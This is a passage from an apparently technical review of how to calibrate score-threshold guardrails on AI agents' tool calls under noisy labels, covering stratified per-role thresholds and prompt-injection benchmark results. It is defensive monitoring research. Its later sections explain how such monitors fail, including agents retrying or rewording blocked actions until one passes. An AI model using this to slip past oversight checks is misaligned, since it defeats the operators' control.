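Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of labels differently. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how unusual that sample looks to the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human-labelled set).

If the judge flags a smaller share of actions in the human-labelled sample than in the large set, the sample probably contains too few violations, and the adjustment raises the estimate. The weight λ is 1 in the original method. A later version, PPI++, uses the weight that minimises the variance.

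The judge's errors don't bias the estimate as long as the human-labelled sample is drawn at random from the same actions, because they affect both of the judge's rates equally. The operator therefore doesn't need to estimate TPR or FPR. Feng and colleagues found in their experiments that prediction-powered methods usually certified more safe systems than their own method did, especially with poor judges. They defend their method as a way to diagnose and choose judges. Their versions of both tests rely on a normal approximation.

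The choice of λ matters when violations are rare. With the judge from the example, 500 random human labels and a true failure rate of 0.5%, human labels alone give a standard error of 0.32 percentage points. Setting λ = 1 raises it to 0.79 points, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. The best λ is about 0.12, which lowers the standard error only to 0.30 points. The 10,000 judge labels then reduce the error as much as about 60 extra human labels would. If the judge's FPR were 0.2%, they would reduce it as much as about 700 would.

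### Choosing among many thresholds

These tests assume that the operator fixed the threshold before seeing the data. If the operator tests 20 thresholds and keeps the loosest that passes, the chance of certifying an unsafe one can be well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold. In the worked example, this lowers the critical value to 2.5%. That is below the judge's 3% FPR, so even a guardrail that allowed no violations would probably fail.

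If the operator tests the thresholds in a fixed order from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 5% significance level instead of a share of it. This works because an unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test. Each threshold allows a different group of actions, though, so the operator has to estimate TPR and FPR again for each group. Another option is to choose the threshold on one dataset and test only that threshold on another.

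CRC avoids multiple testing because its loss can only rise as the threshold loosens. Subtracting expected false violations from the count removes this property. If β and φ are known, the corrected violation rate is

(observed violation rate − φ × share of actions allowed) / (1 − β − φ).

Each additional allowed action raises this estimate if it is labelled "violation" and lowers it slightly if it is labelled "clean". The estimate is right on average at any fixed threshold, but because it can fall as the threshold loosens, the proof of the CRC guarantee no longer applies to the loosest threshold that appears to meet the budget. Using the simpler target of α(1 − β) leaves the observed loss unchanged and keeps the guarantee.

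### Corrections built into threshold selection

Neyman-Pearson classification keeps the rate of the more serious of two errors below a limit with high probability, and makes the other error as rare as possible within that limit. For a guardrail, the more serious error is allowing a violation, so the limit applies to the share of violations that pass. The standard algorithm calibrates only on examples labelled as violations, so clean examples wrongly given that label make the threshold too strict, as the previous section explained.

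Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, correct for this contamination. Let m₀ be the share of labelled violations that are real and m₁ the share of examples labelled clean that are really violations. Both labelled groups are then mixtures of the same two score distributions, which implies

true pass rate = pass rate of labelled violations − M × (pass rate of labelled clean examples − pass rate of labelled violations),

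where M = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁). Everything on the right except M comes from the noisy data. The formula requires the labelling errors to be unrelated to the score among real violations and among clean examples.

In the running example, 10% of actions are violations, β is 20% and φ is 1%. About 10% of the examples labelled as violations are then actually clean, and about 2% of those labelled clean are actually violations, so M is 0.115. At the ideal threshold of 0.946, 10.2% of labelled violations and 81.0% of labelled clean examples pass. The correction subtracts 8.2 points from the 10.2%, which leaves the true pass rate of 2%. The guardrail can keep the ideal threshold and allow 83% of harmless actions, compared with about 20% without the correction.

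With finite data, Yao and colleagues split the labelled violations into three parts: one to train the detector, one to supply candidate thresholds and one to help estimate the correction. For each candidate, they compute an upper bound on the pass rate of labelled violations and subtract the estimated correction. They then keep the loosest candidate that meets the limit. They prove that the true pass rate exceeds α with probability at most δ plus terms that shrink to zero as the samples grow. The proof allows a small slack for error in the estimated correction, but the main experiments set it to zero.

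In a simulation with 1,000 labelled examples per class and 5% of each class mislabelled, α and δ were both set to 10%. The standard algorithm never exceeded the limit in 1,000 runs, but it misclassified 28.7% of the less serious class. The corrected algorithm exceeded the limit in 10.5% of runs, close to the intended 10%, and misclassified 21.8%. A second test used an email dataset with simulated labelling errors, where the serious error was marking a legitimate message as spam. With a random forest, the correction reduced the share of spam that got through from 15.2% to 12.0%, and it exceeded the limit in 8.0% of runs.

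#### Overestimating the noise is dangerous

The guarantee holds only if the operator knows the noise levels or underestimates them. In the same simulation, Yao and colleagues gave the algorithm noise levels of 7% when the true levels were 5%. The serious error exceeded its limit in 13.6% of runs with 200 examples per class and in 46.2% with 2,000. More data made the failure more common because it shrank the safety margin but did not reduce the bias. When they gave the algorithm noise levels of 3% instead, the error exceeded its limit in only 0.5% of runs at the larger sample size, and the classifier still misclassified fewer examples from the less serious class than it did without a correction.

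Unbiased estimates aren't good enough either, since about half of them are too high. The paper reports that the guarantee failed even with simulated estimates centred on the true values. An operator can get a cautious value from an audit instead. If a person rechecks 100 labelled violations and finds that 10 are clean, the 95% lower bound on the contamination is 5.5%. Using that bound and setting m₁ to zero in the running example gives a threshold that allows about 39% of harmless actions. That is nearly twice the share allowed without the correction, but less than half the share that would be allowed with exact knowledge.

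#### Learning the noise from the noisy labels

Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, try to remove the need for outside knowledge of the error rates. They first show that the error rates cannot be determined from noisy labels alone, because redefining one class to include a small share of the other, and adjusting the error rates to match, produces exactly the same observed data. Estimating the rates therefore requires an assumption about the two classes that rules this out.

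This method assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' densities is linear in chosen features. The running example satisfies this exactly, because the log-ratio of violation density to clean density is 3s − 4.5 at score s. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, only one set of error rates fits the data. The algorithm alternates between estimating each example's class probabilities and using them to refit the class model and the error rates. Like the other corrections, it assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class.

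The guarantee is weaker than Yao and colleagues'. The serious error is at most α plus a random term that shrinks like 1/√n, so it can exceed α in any particular run. With normal data, 1,000 examples per class, 5% noise and a 5% limit, the serious error averaged 5.1% over 500 runs, which suggests that many individual runs exceeded the limit. But the other error was lower, at 27.8% compared with 39.8% for Yao and colleagues' algorithm with exact noise levels.

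When the data came from a heavier-tailed distribution that violated the assumption, the serious error rate averaged between 6.0% and 6.3%. It was still about 6% with 5,000 examples per class, so more data will not fix it. Zhang and colleagues describe the slight excess as well within acceptable limits, but it exceeds the 5% limit by about a fifth. Guardrails may face worse violations of the assumption. If some attacks look ordinary and form a separate low-scoring group, a model without features that distinguish them could treat them as clean actions mislabelled as attacks and loosen the threshold.

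The paper finds that the older algorithm can be as conservative as ignoring the noise when only bounds on the noise are available. But as printed, the formula for those bounds always gives the values for perfect labels, which would turn the correction off, and the reported results look as if it was off. The paper also says that combining its estimates with the older algorithm restores the stronger guarantee, which is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that unbiased estimates fail.

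### Conformal sets and online calibration

The same correction works for conformal prediction sets. Suppose there are ten classes, 5% of labels are wrong, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes. If the sets contain 1.5 labels on average and 90% of them include the true label, a wrong label falls inside a set about 6.7% of the time. The sets then cover 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 6.7%, or 85.8%, of the noisy labels. Calibrating to 85.8% instead of 90% removes the excess coverage described earlier. Sesia and colleagues (2024) adapt conformal classification to noisy labels, also assuming that errors depend only on the true class.

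Online calibration adjusts the threshold after every action:

new τ = old τ + η × (α − loss),

where η is a small step size and the loss is 1 for an allowed violation and 0 otherwise. With noisy labels of known error rates, the operator can replace the loss with a corrected one. For β = 20% and φ = 1%, an allowed action counts as 1.25 if its label is "violation" and −0.013 if its label is "clean", while a blocked action still counts as 0. Averaged over the labelling errors, an allowed violation then counts as exactly 1 and an allowed clean action as exactly 0.

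After T actions, the update keeps the average corrected loss below α plus a term proportional to 1/T, even if the actions change over time. This bound holds because the threshold stops falling once it is low enough to block everything. The true violation rate differs from that average by random error, which shrinks like 1/√T if the labelling errors are independent and the assumed error rates are correct.

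Assuming the wrong error rates causes a lasting bias. If β is really 40% when the operator assumes 20%, a budget of 2% produces a violation rate of 2.7%. If φ is really 1% when the operator assumes 2%, the violation rate is 2.8% when allowed clean actions make up 60% of the total. A one-point error in φ therefore raises the violation rate about as much as a 20-point error in β.

### When error rates differ between allowed and blocked actions

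These corrections are also inaccurate if labelling errors depend on the score and the operator estimates TPR and FPR from all proposed actions but applies them to the allowed ones.

In the worked example, suppose the judge's FPR is 3% overall but only 1% among allowed actions. The critical value is still 3.4%. At a true failure rate of 2.7%, the judge flags 3.4% of the allowed actions (0.01 + 0.89 × 0.027), so a guardrail well over its 2% limit would pass about half the time.

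A lower TPR among allowed actions has a smaller effect in this example. If the TPR is 0.40 instead of 0.90 and the FPR is 3%, the true failure rate at which a guardrail passes half the time rises from 0.5% to 1.1%. That is still under the limit because the margin is so wide. An operator who treated the overall rates as exact would use the higher critical value of 4.4%, and a guardrail with a failure rate of 3.8% could pass.

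For a fixed threshold, the remedy is to draw the human-labelled examples from the actions that the guardrail allows. Threshold-selection methods have no such simple remedy, because each candidate threshold allows a different set of actions. Yao and colleagues' correction, for instance, uses the same m₀ and m₁ at every candidate threshold. If the clean examples wrongly labelled as violations mostly have high scores, the guardrail allows few of them, and the correction subtracts real violations.

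## When separate thresholds for separate kinds of action still help

Recalibration and label corrections keep the average violation rate over all arguments within its budget, but a rare role can still have a high rate because it contributes little to the average. Calibrating a separate threshold for each role, known as stratification, addresses this directly. However, each threshold is then calibrated on fewer examples, and an argument with the wrong role label gets the wrong threshold.

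### How an overall budget hides a rare role

The overall violation rate is the average of the rates for each role, weighted by how common the roles are. If a role makes up a share p of all arguments and has a violation rate V, it adds pV to the overall rate. An overall budget α therefore guarantees only that

V ≤ α/p,

and V reaches this limit when the role contains all the violations that get through. Suppose 120 of 1,000 arguments are recipients. A 1% overall budget lets ten violations through, and if all ten are recipients, the violation rate for recipients is 10/120, or 8.3%. This dilution can be large in practice. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, destinations made up about 12% of arguments across the six models and between 6% and 21% for individual models, so a 1% overall budget could permit anywhere from 5% to 17% for destinations.

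Rahman and colleagues also prove that no guardrail calibrated only on overall losses can rule this out. They describe two settings with identical scores and overall losses, where every violation is in a content argument in the first and in a recipient in the second. Such a guardrail behaves the same way in both, so it can guarantee a rate of α for recipients only by holding the overall rate to αp. For a 1% guarantee at p = 0.12, the overall rate has to stay below 0.12%, even in the setting where nobody attacks a recipient.

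The proof depends on what the calibration rule counts and does not require several thresholds. An operator who knows the roles in the calibration set can compute a threshold for each role and apply the strictest one to every argument. Every role then stays within its budget, because a stricter threshold never lets more violations through. Separate thresholds make the guardrail more useful, because the other roles can have less strict thresholds.

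In the running example, violations have a mean score of 3 and harmless arguments a mean of 0, both with standard deviation 1. Suppose 12% of arguments are recipients, half of the recipients are violations, and no other arguments are violations. A 1% budget for recipients then allows 2% of violations to pass, so the recipient threshold is 0.946 without noise and 0.095 after recalibration with noise of σ = 1.

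| Guardrail | Violation rate for recipients | Harmless arguments allowed without noise | Harmless arguments allowed at σ = 1, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 1% overall budget | 8.3% | 98% | 88% |
| One threshold, strict enough for recipients | 1% | 83% | 53% |
| Separate thresholds | 1% | 99% | 97% |

Separate thresholds become more valuable as the detector gets noisier. Without noise they allow 16 percentage points more harmless arguments than the strict shared threshold, and at σ = 1 they allow 44 points more, because the stricter threshold applies only to recipients. This example favours separate thresholds as much as any could, since the other roles contain no violations and need no threshold. If every role had the same scores, the same prevalence of violations and the same budget, the separate thresholds would be equal apart from chance, and splitting the data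 would only make them less reliable.

### Why recalibrating a shared threshold leaves dilution in place

In the first row of the table, noise with σ = 1 raises the overall violation rate from 1% to 1.5% and the rate for recipients from 8.3% to 12.3%. Recalibrating the shared threshold returns both rates to their original values. The limit α/p doesn't depend on the noise, so recalibration can only restore the original dilution.

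With a shared threshold, the overall rate also depends on the mix of roles. In this example, it doubles to 2% if recipients make up 24% of arguments instead of 12%, with the same scores and the same share of violations. If each role has its own threshold and a rate of at most 1%, the overall rate is at most 1% for any mix.

Rahman and colleagues found dilution in both of their benchmarks. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a shared threshold with a 10% overall budget gave destinations a violation rate of 10.5% in one split and 5.0% on average over 20 splits. With GPT-4o-mini on InjecAgent, the same budget gave an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but every attacked destination got through. Violations were probably so rare on InjecAgent that the guardrail could meet the 10% budget without blocking any. The per-role thresholds let no destination violations through in either case.

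They also tried to fix the shared threshold by changing how it counts losses, for example by giving more weight to risky or rare roles. Each of the four versions exceeded a 1% limit for destinations on at least one model, and the worst reached 21.2%. Per-role thresholds stayed at or below 0.3%. These results use the score that reads the attacker's own text. The comparison may also have used unequal budgets, because one version's range across models, 1.1% to 5.0%, matches the range the paper reports elsewhere for a shared threshold with a 10% overall budget.

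### Shared and separate thresholds on recorded agent runs

The most informative experiment separates the effect of giving each role its own threshold from the effect of choosing thresholds with the conformal rule. Rahman and colleagues calibrated four guardrails on one set of attacks and models, then applied them unchanged to eight combinations of new attacks and models. They set the budget for destinations at 2% and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. They then recalibrated the per-role guardrails on data from the new conditions.

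| Threshold | Compliance when frozen | Worst violation rate when frozen | Compliance after recalibration | Worst violation rate after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, shared | 65.6% | 2.9% | not in the comparison | not in the comparison |
| Conformal, shared | 57.5% | 5.2% | not in the comparison | not in the comparison |
| Fixed, per role | 100% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| Conformal, per role | 100% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 0.8% |

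With frozen thresholds, all of the improvement came from setting a separate threshold for each role. This raised compliance by 34 points for the fixed threshold and by 42.5 points for the conformal one. The conformal rule did not improve compliance when each role had its own threshold, and it was associated with slightly lower compliance when roles shared one. It helped only after recalibration, raising compliance by 8 points, although the evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.028).

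The results under score noise are harder to interpret because Rahman and colleagues recalibrated only the per-role method. Its lead in compliance over a range of noise levels (95% to 100%, against 45% to 63%) therefore mixes the effects of stratification and recalibration. The nine-stage noise test gives a cleaner comparison because it includes a per-role threshold that also stayed fixed. That threshold remained within the 2% budget, but it probably started much further below the budget than the shared threshold did. If it started at the bottom of its range of 0.5% to 1.0%, it was 1.5 points under, whereas the shared threshold was only 0.3 points under.

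Rahman and colleagues also report results with both methods recalibrated. The per-role method leads in compliance by 36.2 points in the main text and by 28.7 points under detector noise in the supplement. These figures almost certainly come from different tests. Both p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results and cannot give a p-value below a minimum set by the number of pairs. With 20 pairs, the minimum for an exact two-sided test is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The p-value for the 28.7-point lead is 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, so that test must have used more than 20 pairs. The p-value for the 36.2-point lead is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is consistent with one pair for each of the 20 seeds.

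The paper doesn't explain the difference. The supplement's test may pair results at each noise level as well as for each seed. The 36.2-point figure appears among the results for new attacks and models, directly after a sentence about noise, so it could refer to either. If it refers to the new attacks and models, the recalibrated shared threshold had a compliance rate of about 61%, which would be the result missing from the table. Either way, dilution predicts a large gap between the two methods after both have been recalibrated.

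### How much of the gain is strictness

Two guardrails that use the same score and the same threshold for recipients will allow the same recipients, whether or not they also use that threshold for other roles. The lower violation rates for destinations must therefore come from stricter thresholds for destinations. Stratification helped if it made thresholds stricter for the roles that needed it without doing so for the others.

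In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, using separate thresholds doesn't seem to have prevented interference with harmless arguments. The per-role guardrail blocked or changed 30.6% of them, compared with 6.6% for the shared-threshold baseline. When the guardrail rejected every call it flagged, the agents completed 9.9% of tasks under the per-role guardrail, 27.2% under the baseline and 35.1% with no guardrail. Restoring trusted values instead of rejecting calls narrowed the gap between the two guardrails, with completion rates of 25.2% and 32.3%. However, the per-role guardrail reduced the share of attacked runs in which a high-risk argument leaked from 2.1% to zero.

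Destinations make up about 12% of arguments, so a guardrail that blocked every harmless destination and nothing else would have an over-intervention rate of about 12%. If the 30.6% over-intervention rate covers all harmless arguments, as the paper's definition implies, more than half of it must come from other roles. Some of those roles also carry high risk, but much of the over-intervention may come from thresholds stricter than those roles require.

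But blocking more arguments is not enough to meet the destination budget. Another baseline, modelled on a system called FIDES that labels each value by how far its source can be trusted, blocked or changed 30.4% of harmless arguments, almost exactly as many as the per-role guardrail. It met the destination budget only 48% of the time, compared with 100% for the per-role guardrail. Because this baseline uses labels instead of score thresholds, the comparison does not directly test stratification.

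A test on unfamiliar tools gives a better comparison. Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four settings and applied the frozen thresholds to the remaining one, which gave 24 combinations of model and setting. The budget was again 2%.

| Threshold | Combinations within budget | Worst violation rate | Over-intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, shared | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
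| Conformal, shared | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed, per role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Conformal, per role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

The conformal shared threshold blocked more harmless arguments than the fixed per-role thresholds, yet it met the budget in only 12 combinations, compared with 19 for the per-role thresholds. In this comparison, the per-role thresholds made better use of interventions. The increase from 19 to 24 combinations is less clear evidence for the conformal rule, because over-intervention also rose by 9 points.

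A decisive test would be to tune a shared threshold until it blocked the same share of harmless arguments as the per-role guardrail, then compare the violation rates for destinations. Rahman and colleagues do not report this test. In the running example, the separate thresholds block 1.1% of harmless arguments. A shared threshold of about 2.29 would block the same share, but the violation rate for recipients would be 12% instead of 1%. The advantage of separate thresholds would shrink if the other roles also contained low-scoring violations, and vanish if all roles were alike.

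### A comparison at equal strictness

Salem and colleagues ran such a test, using the science questions from their label-noise experiment. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard, and again limited errors to 10% of the answers given. The calibration set had equal numbers of each, while half of the test questions were hard and 17% were easy.

With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 random splits and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither did in any split. The third model, Gemma-3-4B, ranked its own errors poorly, and separate thresholds only reduced the share of splits in which it exceeded the limit from 15% to 11%. The separate thresholds were also much stricter on average. With Qwen3-4B, 3.4% of the answers given were wrong, compared with 9.9% under the single threshold.

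Salem and colleagues then removed the difference in strictness by setting a single threshold to allow exactly as many answers as their hierarchical method, which gives nested groups their own thresholds. They recorded how often each method exceeded the limit in its worst group. For Qwen3-4B, both methods did so in 1.0% of splits, with or without the change in the mix of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two rates were within 0.2 points of each other. The hierarchical method did better only for Gemma-3-4B under the changed mix, where it exceeded the limit in 5.4% of splits, compared with 8.6% for the matched single threshold. The ordinary single threshold, which allowed more answers, exceeded the limit in its worst group in 70% to 96% of splits. Salem and colleagues conclude that most of their method's apparent advantage came from answering fewer questions.

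This result is less surprising than it looks, and less relevant to roles, because the groups are defined by the same uncertainty score that the thresholds apply to. By default, a question is easy if the model's uncertainty score is in the lowest third and hard if it is in the highest third. With a single threshold that lets it answer 48% of questions, the model therefore answers all the easy ones, nearly half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Separate thresholds can give a different result only if the model refuses some questions while answering others with higher uncertainty. An argument's role does not depend on its risk score, so a recipient and a message body with the same score can need different decisions.

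When Salem and colleagues used another model's score to define difficulty, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of splits, and separate thresholds did so in 2% to 7%. The failure therefore does not depend on grouping by the model's own score. But the equal-strictness test appears to use only groups based on that score, so it doesn't show how much separate thresholds would help when groups and scores are less closely related. It does show that an operator should try an equally strict shared threshold before crediting separate thresholds with the whole improvement.

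### Roles with too few examples

In Rahman and colleagues' data, the credential role had at most 22 calibration arguments per split, which is below the minimum calibration size. The smallest budget that the rule could certify for this role, averaged over the splits, ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, far above the intended 1%.

They therefore pooled credentials with destinations and commands. The pooled groups had roughly 200 to 700 arguments, enough for a 1% budget with every model. Pooling also reintroduces dilution. GPT-4o's pooled group had about 500 arguments. If 15 were credentials, they would make up 3% of the group, and a 1% budget for the group would permit a violation rate of up to 33% for credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore claim no separate certificate for credentials.

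They observed no credential violations getting through, but the sample was small, with about 91 credentials across all six models. Even if all 91 were independent and none was an allowed violation, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the violation rate would be 3.2%. Certifying a 1% bound takes about 300 credentials. Until an operator has that many, sending every credential to a person may be better than relying on a pooled threshold. Credentials are rare, so this adds few interventions.

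Covering several roles at once also takes more data. If an operator wants 95% confidence that all six roles are within budget together, the simplest method is to give each role a sixth of the 5% chance of failure. Each role then needs at least 477 examples for a 1% budget, up from 299. When Salem and colleagues left out this adjustment on a benchmark with 57 subjects, the share of splits that exceeded the error limit rose from 0.6% to 14.0%. The model answered fewer than 2% of the questions in either case, so the result mainly confirms the theory.

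As an alternative to pooling, their hierarchical method applies a broader group's threshold to groups that are too small to have their own. But it also applies that threshold to answers that their own group's threshold rejected, and may accept them. The guarantee for the broader group then covers the leftover answers from all its subgroups together. In a guardrail, a recipient blocked by the recipient threshold could pass under a general one, and dilution would again affect rare recipients among those leftovers. An operator can avoid this by using the general threshold only for roles that have none of their own.

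### One wrong label in a small group

Small groups are also more exposed to label noise. With n = 150 and a 1% budget, the calibration rule requires

(k + 1)/151 ≤ 0.01,

so k must be zero. The same is true for any group of 99 to 198 examples. The threshold then sits just below the lowest-scoring example labelled as a violation, and a single wrong label can determine it.

Suppose a role has 75 violations and 75 harmless arguments, with the scores of the running example. With correct labels, the threshold is typically about 0.64, which allows 74% of harmless arguments. If the labeller marks one randomly chosen harmless argument as a violation, that argument scores below 0 half of the time. The threshold then also falls below 0, and the guardrail allows less than half of the harmless arguments. If the false-violation rate φ is 1%, the chance of at least one such error among the 75 harmless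 arguments is 53%.

In a set ten times as large, the same error rate does much less damage. The rule tolerates 14 labelled violations out of 1,500 examples, and the labeller adds about seven or eight false ones. The threshold is then near 0.75, and the guardrail allows about 77% of harmless arguments, compared with 83% if the labels were correct. False labels always reduce the share of harmless arguments allowed, but the reduction is predictable in a large set, while in a small one it depends on which one or two examples are mislabelled.

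Missed violations matter less with 150 examples, because the rule rounds the number of violations it allows down to a whole number, which here is zero. If the examples are independent, the true violation rate then averages 1/151, or 0.66%. If the labeller misses 20% of violations at random, that average rises to 0.83%, still under the 1% limit. With 199 examples, the rule allows one violation and the average reaches the full 1%, so the same miss rate raises it to 1.25%.

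A small role has few enough labelled violations that a second person can check them all, and they should start with the lowest-scoring ones. In the example with 150 arguments, that means about 76 checks, and correcting the lowest label could restore most of the lost usefulness. Someone should also check a sample of low-scoring arguments labelled clean, because reviewing only the labelled violations can only loosen the threshold.

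### When the role itself is wrong

To use separate thresholds, a guardrail must determine which one applies. Clarkson and colleagues similarly point out that separate thresholds for clean and contaminated data would work only if someone knew which examples were contaminated. An argument's role usually comes from a person's annotation of the tool or from an automatic procedure, and both produce errors.

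The violation rate for a true role is a weighted average over the thresholds that its members actually receive:

V(true role) = Σ (share of its members given threshold j) × (their violation rate under threshold j).

Suppose recipients have a violation rate of 0.5% under their own threshold and 15% under the content threshold. If the guardrail treats 10% of recipients as content, the rate for all recipients is

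0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15% = 1.95%.

More than three quarters of the allowed violations come from the tenth of recipients that the guardrail misassigns. To keep the violation rate for recipients under 2%, the guardrail can misassign at most 10.3% of them, and to keep it under 1%, at most 3.4%. Fan and colleagues' automatic procedure has an overall error rate of 12.9%. If the guardrail misassigned that share of recipients and treated them all as content, the violation rate for recipients would be 2.4%.

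An operator who knows these figures can tighten the recipient threshold to compensate for the errors. With a 2% budget and 10% of recipients misassigned, the rate under the correct threshold must be at most (2% − 1.5%)/0.9, or 0.56%. For a 1% budget, no recipient threshold is strict enough, because the misassigned recipients alone contribute 1.5%, so the operator would have to tighten the content threshold as well. The calculation assumes that role errors are unrelated to the score and to whether an argument is a violation.

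#### Role errors in the calibration data

Role errors also affect calibration. If they occur in the same way in calibration and deployment, the CRC guarantee holds for every *labelled* role but can fail badly for the true roles. Suppose that of every 1,000 arguments, 120 are recipients and 880 are content, and that 60 of the recipients and none of the content are violations. If 10% of each group is given the other role's label, the labelled recipients are 108 real ones and 88 pieces of content. A 1% budget for these 196 arguments allows about two violations, both among the 108 real recipients, which is a rate of 1.8% for that group.

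The 804 items labelled as content are 792 pieces of real content and 12 recipients, of which six are violations. Six out of 804 is 0.75%, so the rule meets a 1% budget for content without blocking anything, and all six violations get through. In total, about eight of the 120 recipients are violations that the rule allows, a rate of 6.6%. The limit with one shared threshold was 8.3%, so a 10% role error rate undoes most of the benefit of stratification in this example.

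A budget on the pass rate of violations avoids the problem here because it excludes harmless content. The six violations labelled as content would be the only violations in that group, so a 2% budget would hold their pass rate to 2%. With six per 1,000 arguments, though, collecting the minimum of 49 violations would take about 8,200 arguments. If content had many violations of its own, the misassigned recipients would again be a small minority, and their failures could have little effect on the average.

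#### Measured effects

When Rahman and colleagues corrupted 10% of the role labels, the violation rate for destinations was 1.9% with per-role thresholds and 4.1% with the shared-threshold baseline. With 30% corrupted, the rates were 4.5% and 9.7%. Per-role thresholds did better at both levels, but at 30% their rate was more than twice the 2% budget used in the other noise tests.

The baseline's results are puzzling because role errors should not change which destinations pass a shared threshold, yet its rate more than doubled between the two noise levels. The corrupted labels may have decided which arguments counted as destinations in the measurement, or the baseline may have used the roles in some way the paper doesn't describe. At both noise levels the baseline's rate was 2.2 times that of the per-role thresholds, which would fit a measurement error common to the two methods. The paper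 doesn't state whether the corruption affected calibration, enforcement or both. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much protection remains when there are role errors.

### Choosing a threshold when the role is uncertain

When an argument's role is ambiguous, the most cautious choice is to apply the strictest threshold among its plausible roles. For example, an argument named "query" that could be content or a command gets the command threshold if that is lower. As long as the true role is among the plausible ones, no argument gets a looser threshold than its role requires, so every role stays within its budget. If the list of plausible roles contains the true one 99% of the time, the violation rate for recipients in the example above falls from 1.95% to at most about 0.65%.

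The drawback is that the guardrail blocks more harmless arguments whose role is unclear. In the running example, content that needs no threshold of its own would have to meet the recipient threshold, which allows 83% of harmless arguments without noise and 53% after recalibration at σ = 1. If 10% of content is ambiguous, the guardrail blocks an extra 1.7% of all harmless content without noise and an extra 4.7% after recalibration.

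Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, discuss the same rule for prediction intervals. When an example belongs to several overlapping groups, an earlier method gives it roughly the widest interval any of those groups would receive. They note that this is valid but can be far too cautious when some groups are much noisier than others. Splitting the overlaps into their own groups, such as "content or command", avoids the excess caution, but each new group may contain only a small share of the data. The paper instead uses a second dataset to combine the groups' predictors. The extra error in a group of n examples then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For 150 examples, 1/√n is about 8%, so this guarantee is of little use for a 1% budget on a rare role.

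#### Fractional membership

Another option is to let an argument belong partly to each role. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, developed a method of this kind for prediction sets when group membership is unobserved. It starts from the probability that each example belongs to each group, and calculates the example's threshold as a weighted sum. If an argument has a 70% chance of being a recipient and a 30% chance of being content, its threshold is

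τ = 0.7 × b(recipient) + 0.3 × b(content).

The method chooses all the b values together by quantile regression. Adapted to a guardrail with a 2% limit on the pass rate, this would mean fitting the b values so that about 2% of labelled violations fall below their own thresholds. The same condition has to hold for each role, with each violation weighted by its probability of having that role, so one that is 70% likely to be a recipient counts as 0.7 of a recipient. The weighted pass rate for recipients then estimates the pass rate for true recipients, even though nobody knows which violations those are.

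The theory assumes that the membership probabilities are correct and that the score adds no information about the true role beyond what those probabilities are based on. An overconfident role classifier violates the first assumption. The second can fail if the classifier looks only at an argument's name while the risk score also reflects its value. The guarantee also covers only the average over a role, so recipients that look like content still get looser thresholds, offset by stricter thresholds for other recipients.

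The sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. Bairaktari and colleagues bound the difference between the actual and intended coverage for each group. One term of the bound, for a 2% error rate and 95% confidence, is

(0.98/p) × √(8.76/n),

where p is the group's share of the data and n is the total number of calibration examples. With p = 0.12 and n = 10,000, this term alone is 24 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take almost six million examples. The bound covers the worst case and real errors should be much smaller, but it can't certify a 2% budget on a realistic amount of data.

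Bairaktari and colleagues predicted incomes in up to 31 US states without telling the method which state each person lived in. With 4,000 calibration examples per state, fractional membership brought average coverage closer to its target than the alternatives, including the rule that uses the strictest threshold of any group. This measure counts both too much and too little coverage as error, so the result doesn't mean that the strictest-threshold rule was unsafe. In a second test, on toxic comments that mention demographic groups, fractional membership performed best when groups averaged more than 500 calibration examples. With 250 per group, using a separate threshold for each class of comment was more accurate. The method may therefore suit common roles that are hard to tell apart, such as content and commands, but a role with 22 examples would still need pooling, blocking or human review.

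## When the errors are not random

Most of the calculations so far treat errors as random and unrelated to the action, to other errors or to anyone's choices. This assumption is fairly accurate for rounding in a detector or an annotator's slip, but it fails when an agent tries again after a refusal, an attacker chooses what to submit, or a reviewer labels only the actions that look suspicious.

### Repeated tries

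A 2% pass rate refers to one attempt. If an agent can resubmit a blocked violation and the detector draws a completely new score each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%.

Fresh noise on an unchanged action does less damage because most of the score stays the same. The table uses the running example, with the threshold recalibrated so that 2% of violations pass on a single attempt.

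| What changes between attempts | Pass rate, one attempt | Pass rate, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| Noise with σ = 0.5 | 2% | 7.2% |
| Noise with σ = 1 | 2% | 12.0% |
| The whole score | 2% | 18.3% |

An operator can produce the case in the first row by storing each action's score and reusing it whenever the identical action recurs. Setting the detector's temperature to zero is not quite enough, because batching can still change the score.

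A stored score covers only exact repeats, though. An agent whose email is blocked will often reword it, and each new wording gets its own score. If each wording has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is between 2% and 20%, depending on how correlated their scores are. An agent that learns from each refusal can exceed 20%, because its later wordings become more likely to pass.

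The operator can allow for retries by calibrating on the lowest score from ten attempts. At σ = 1, this lowers the threshold from 0.095 to about −0.96 and reduces the chance that a harmless action passes on its first attempt from 53% to 25%. Sending the task to a person after the second refusal would probably be less disruptive.

### Repeated alarms within one task

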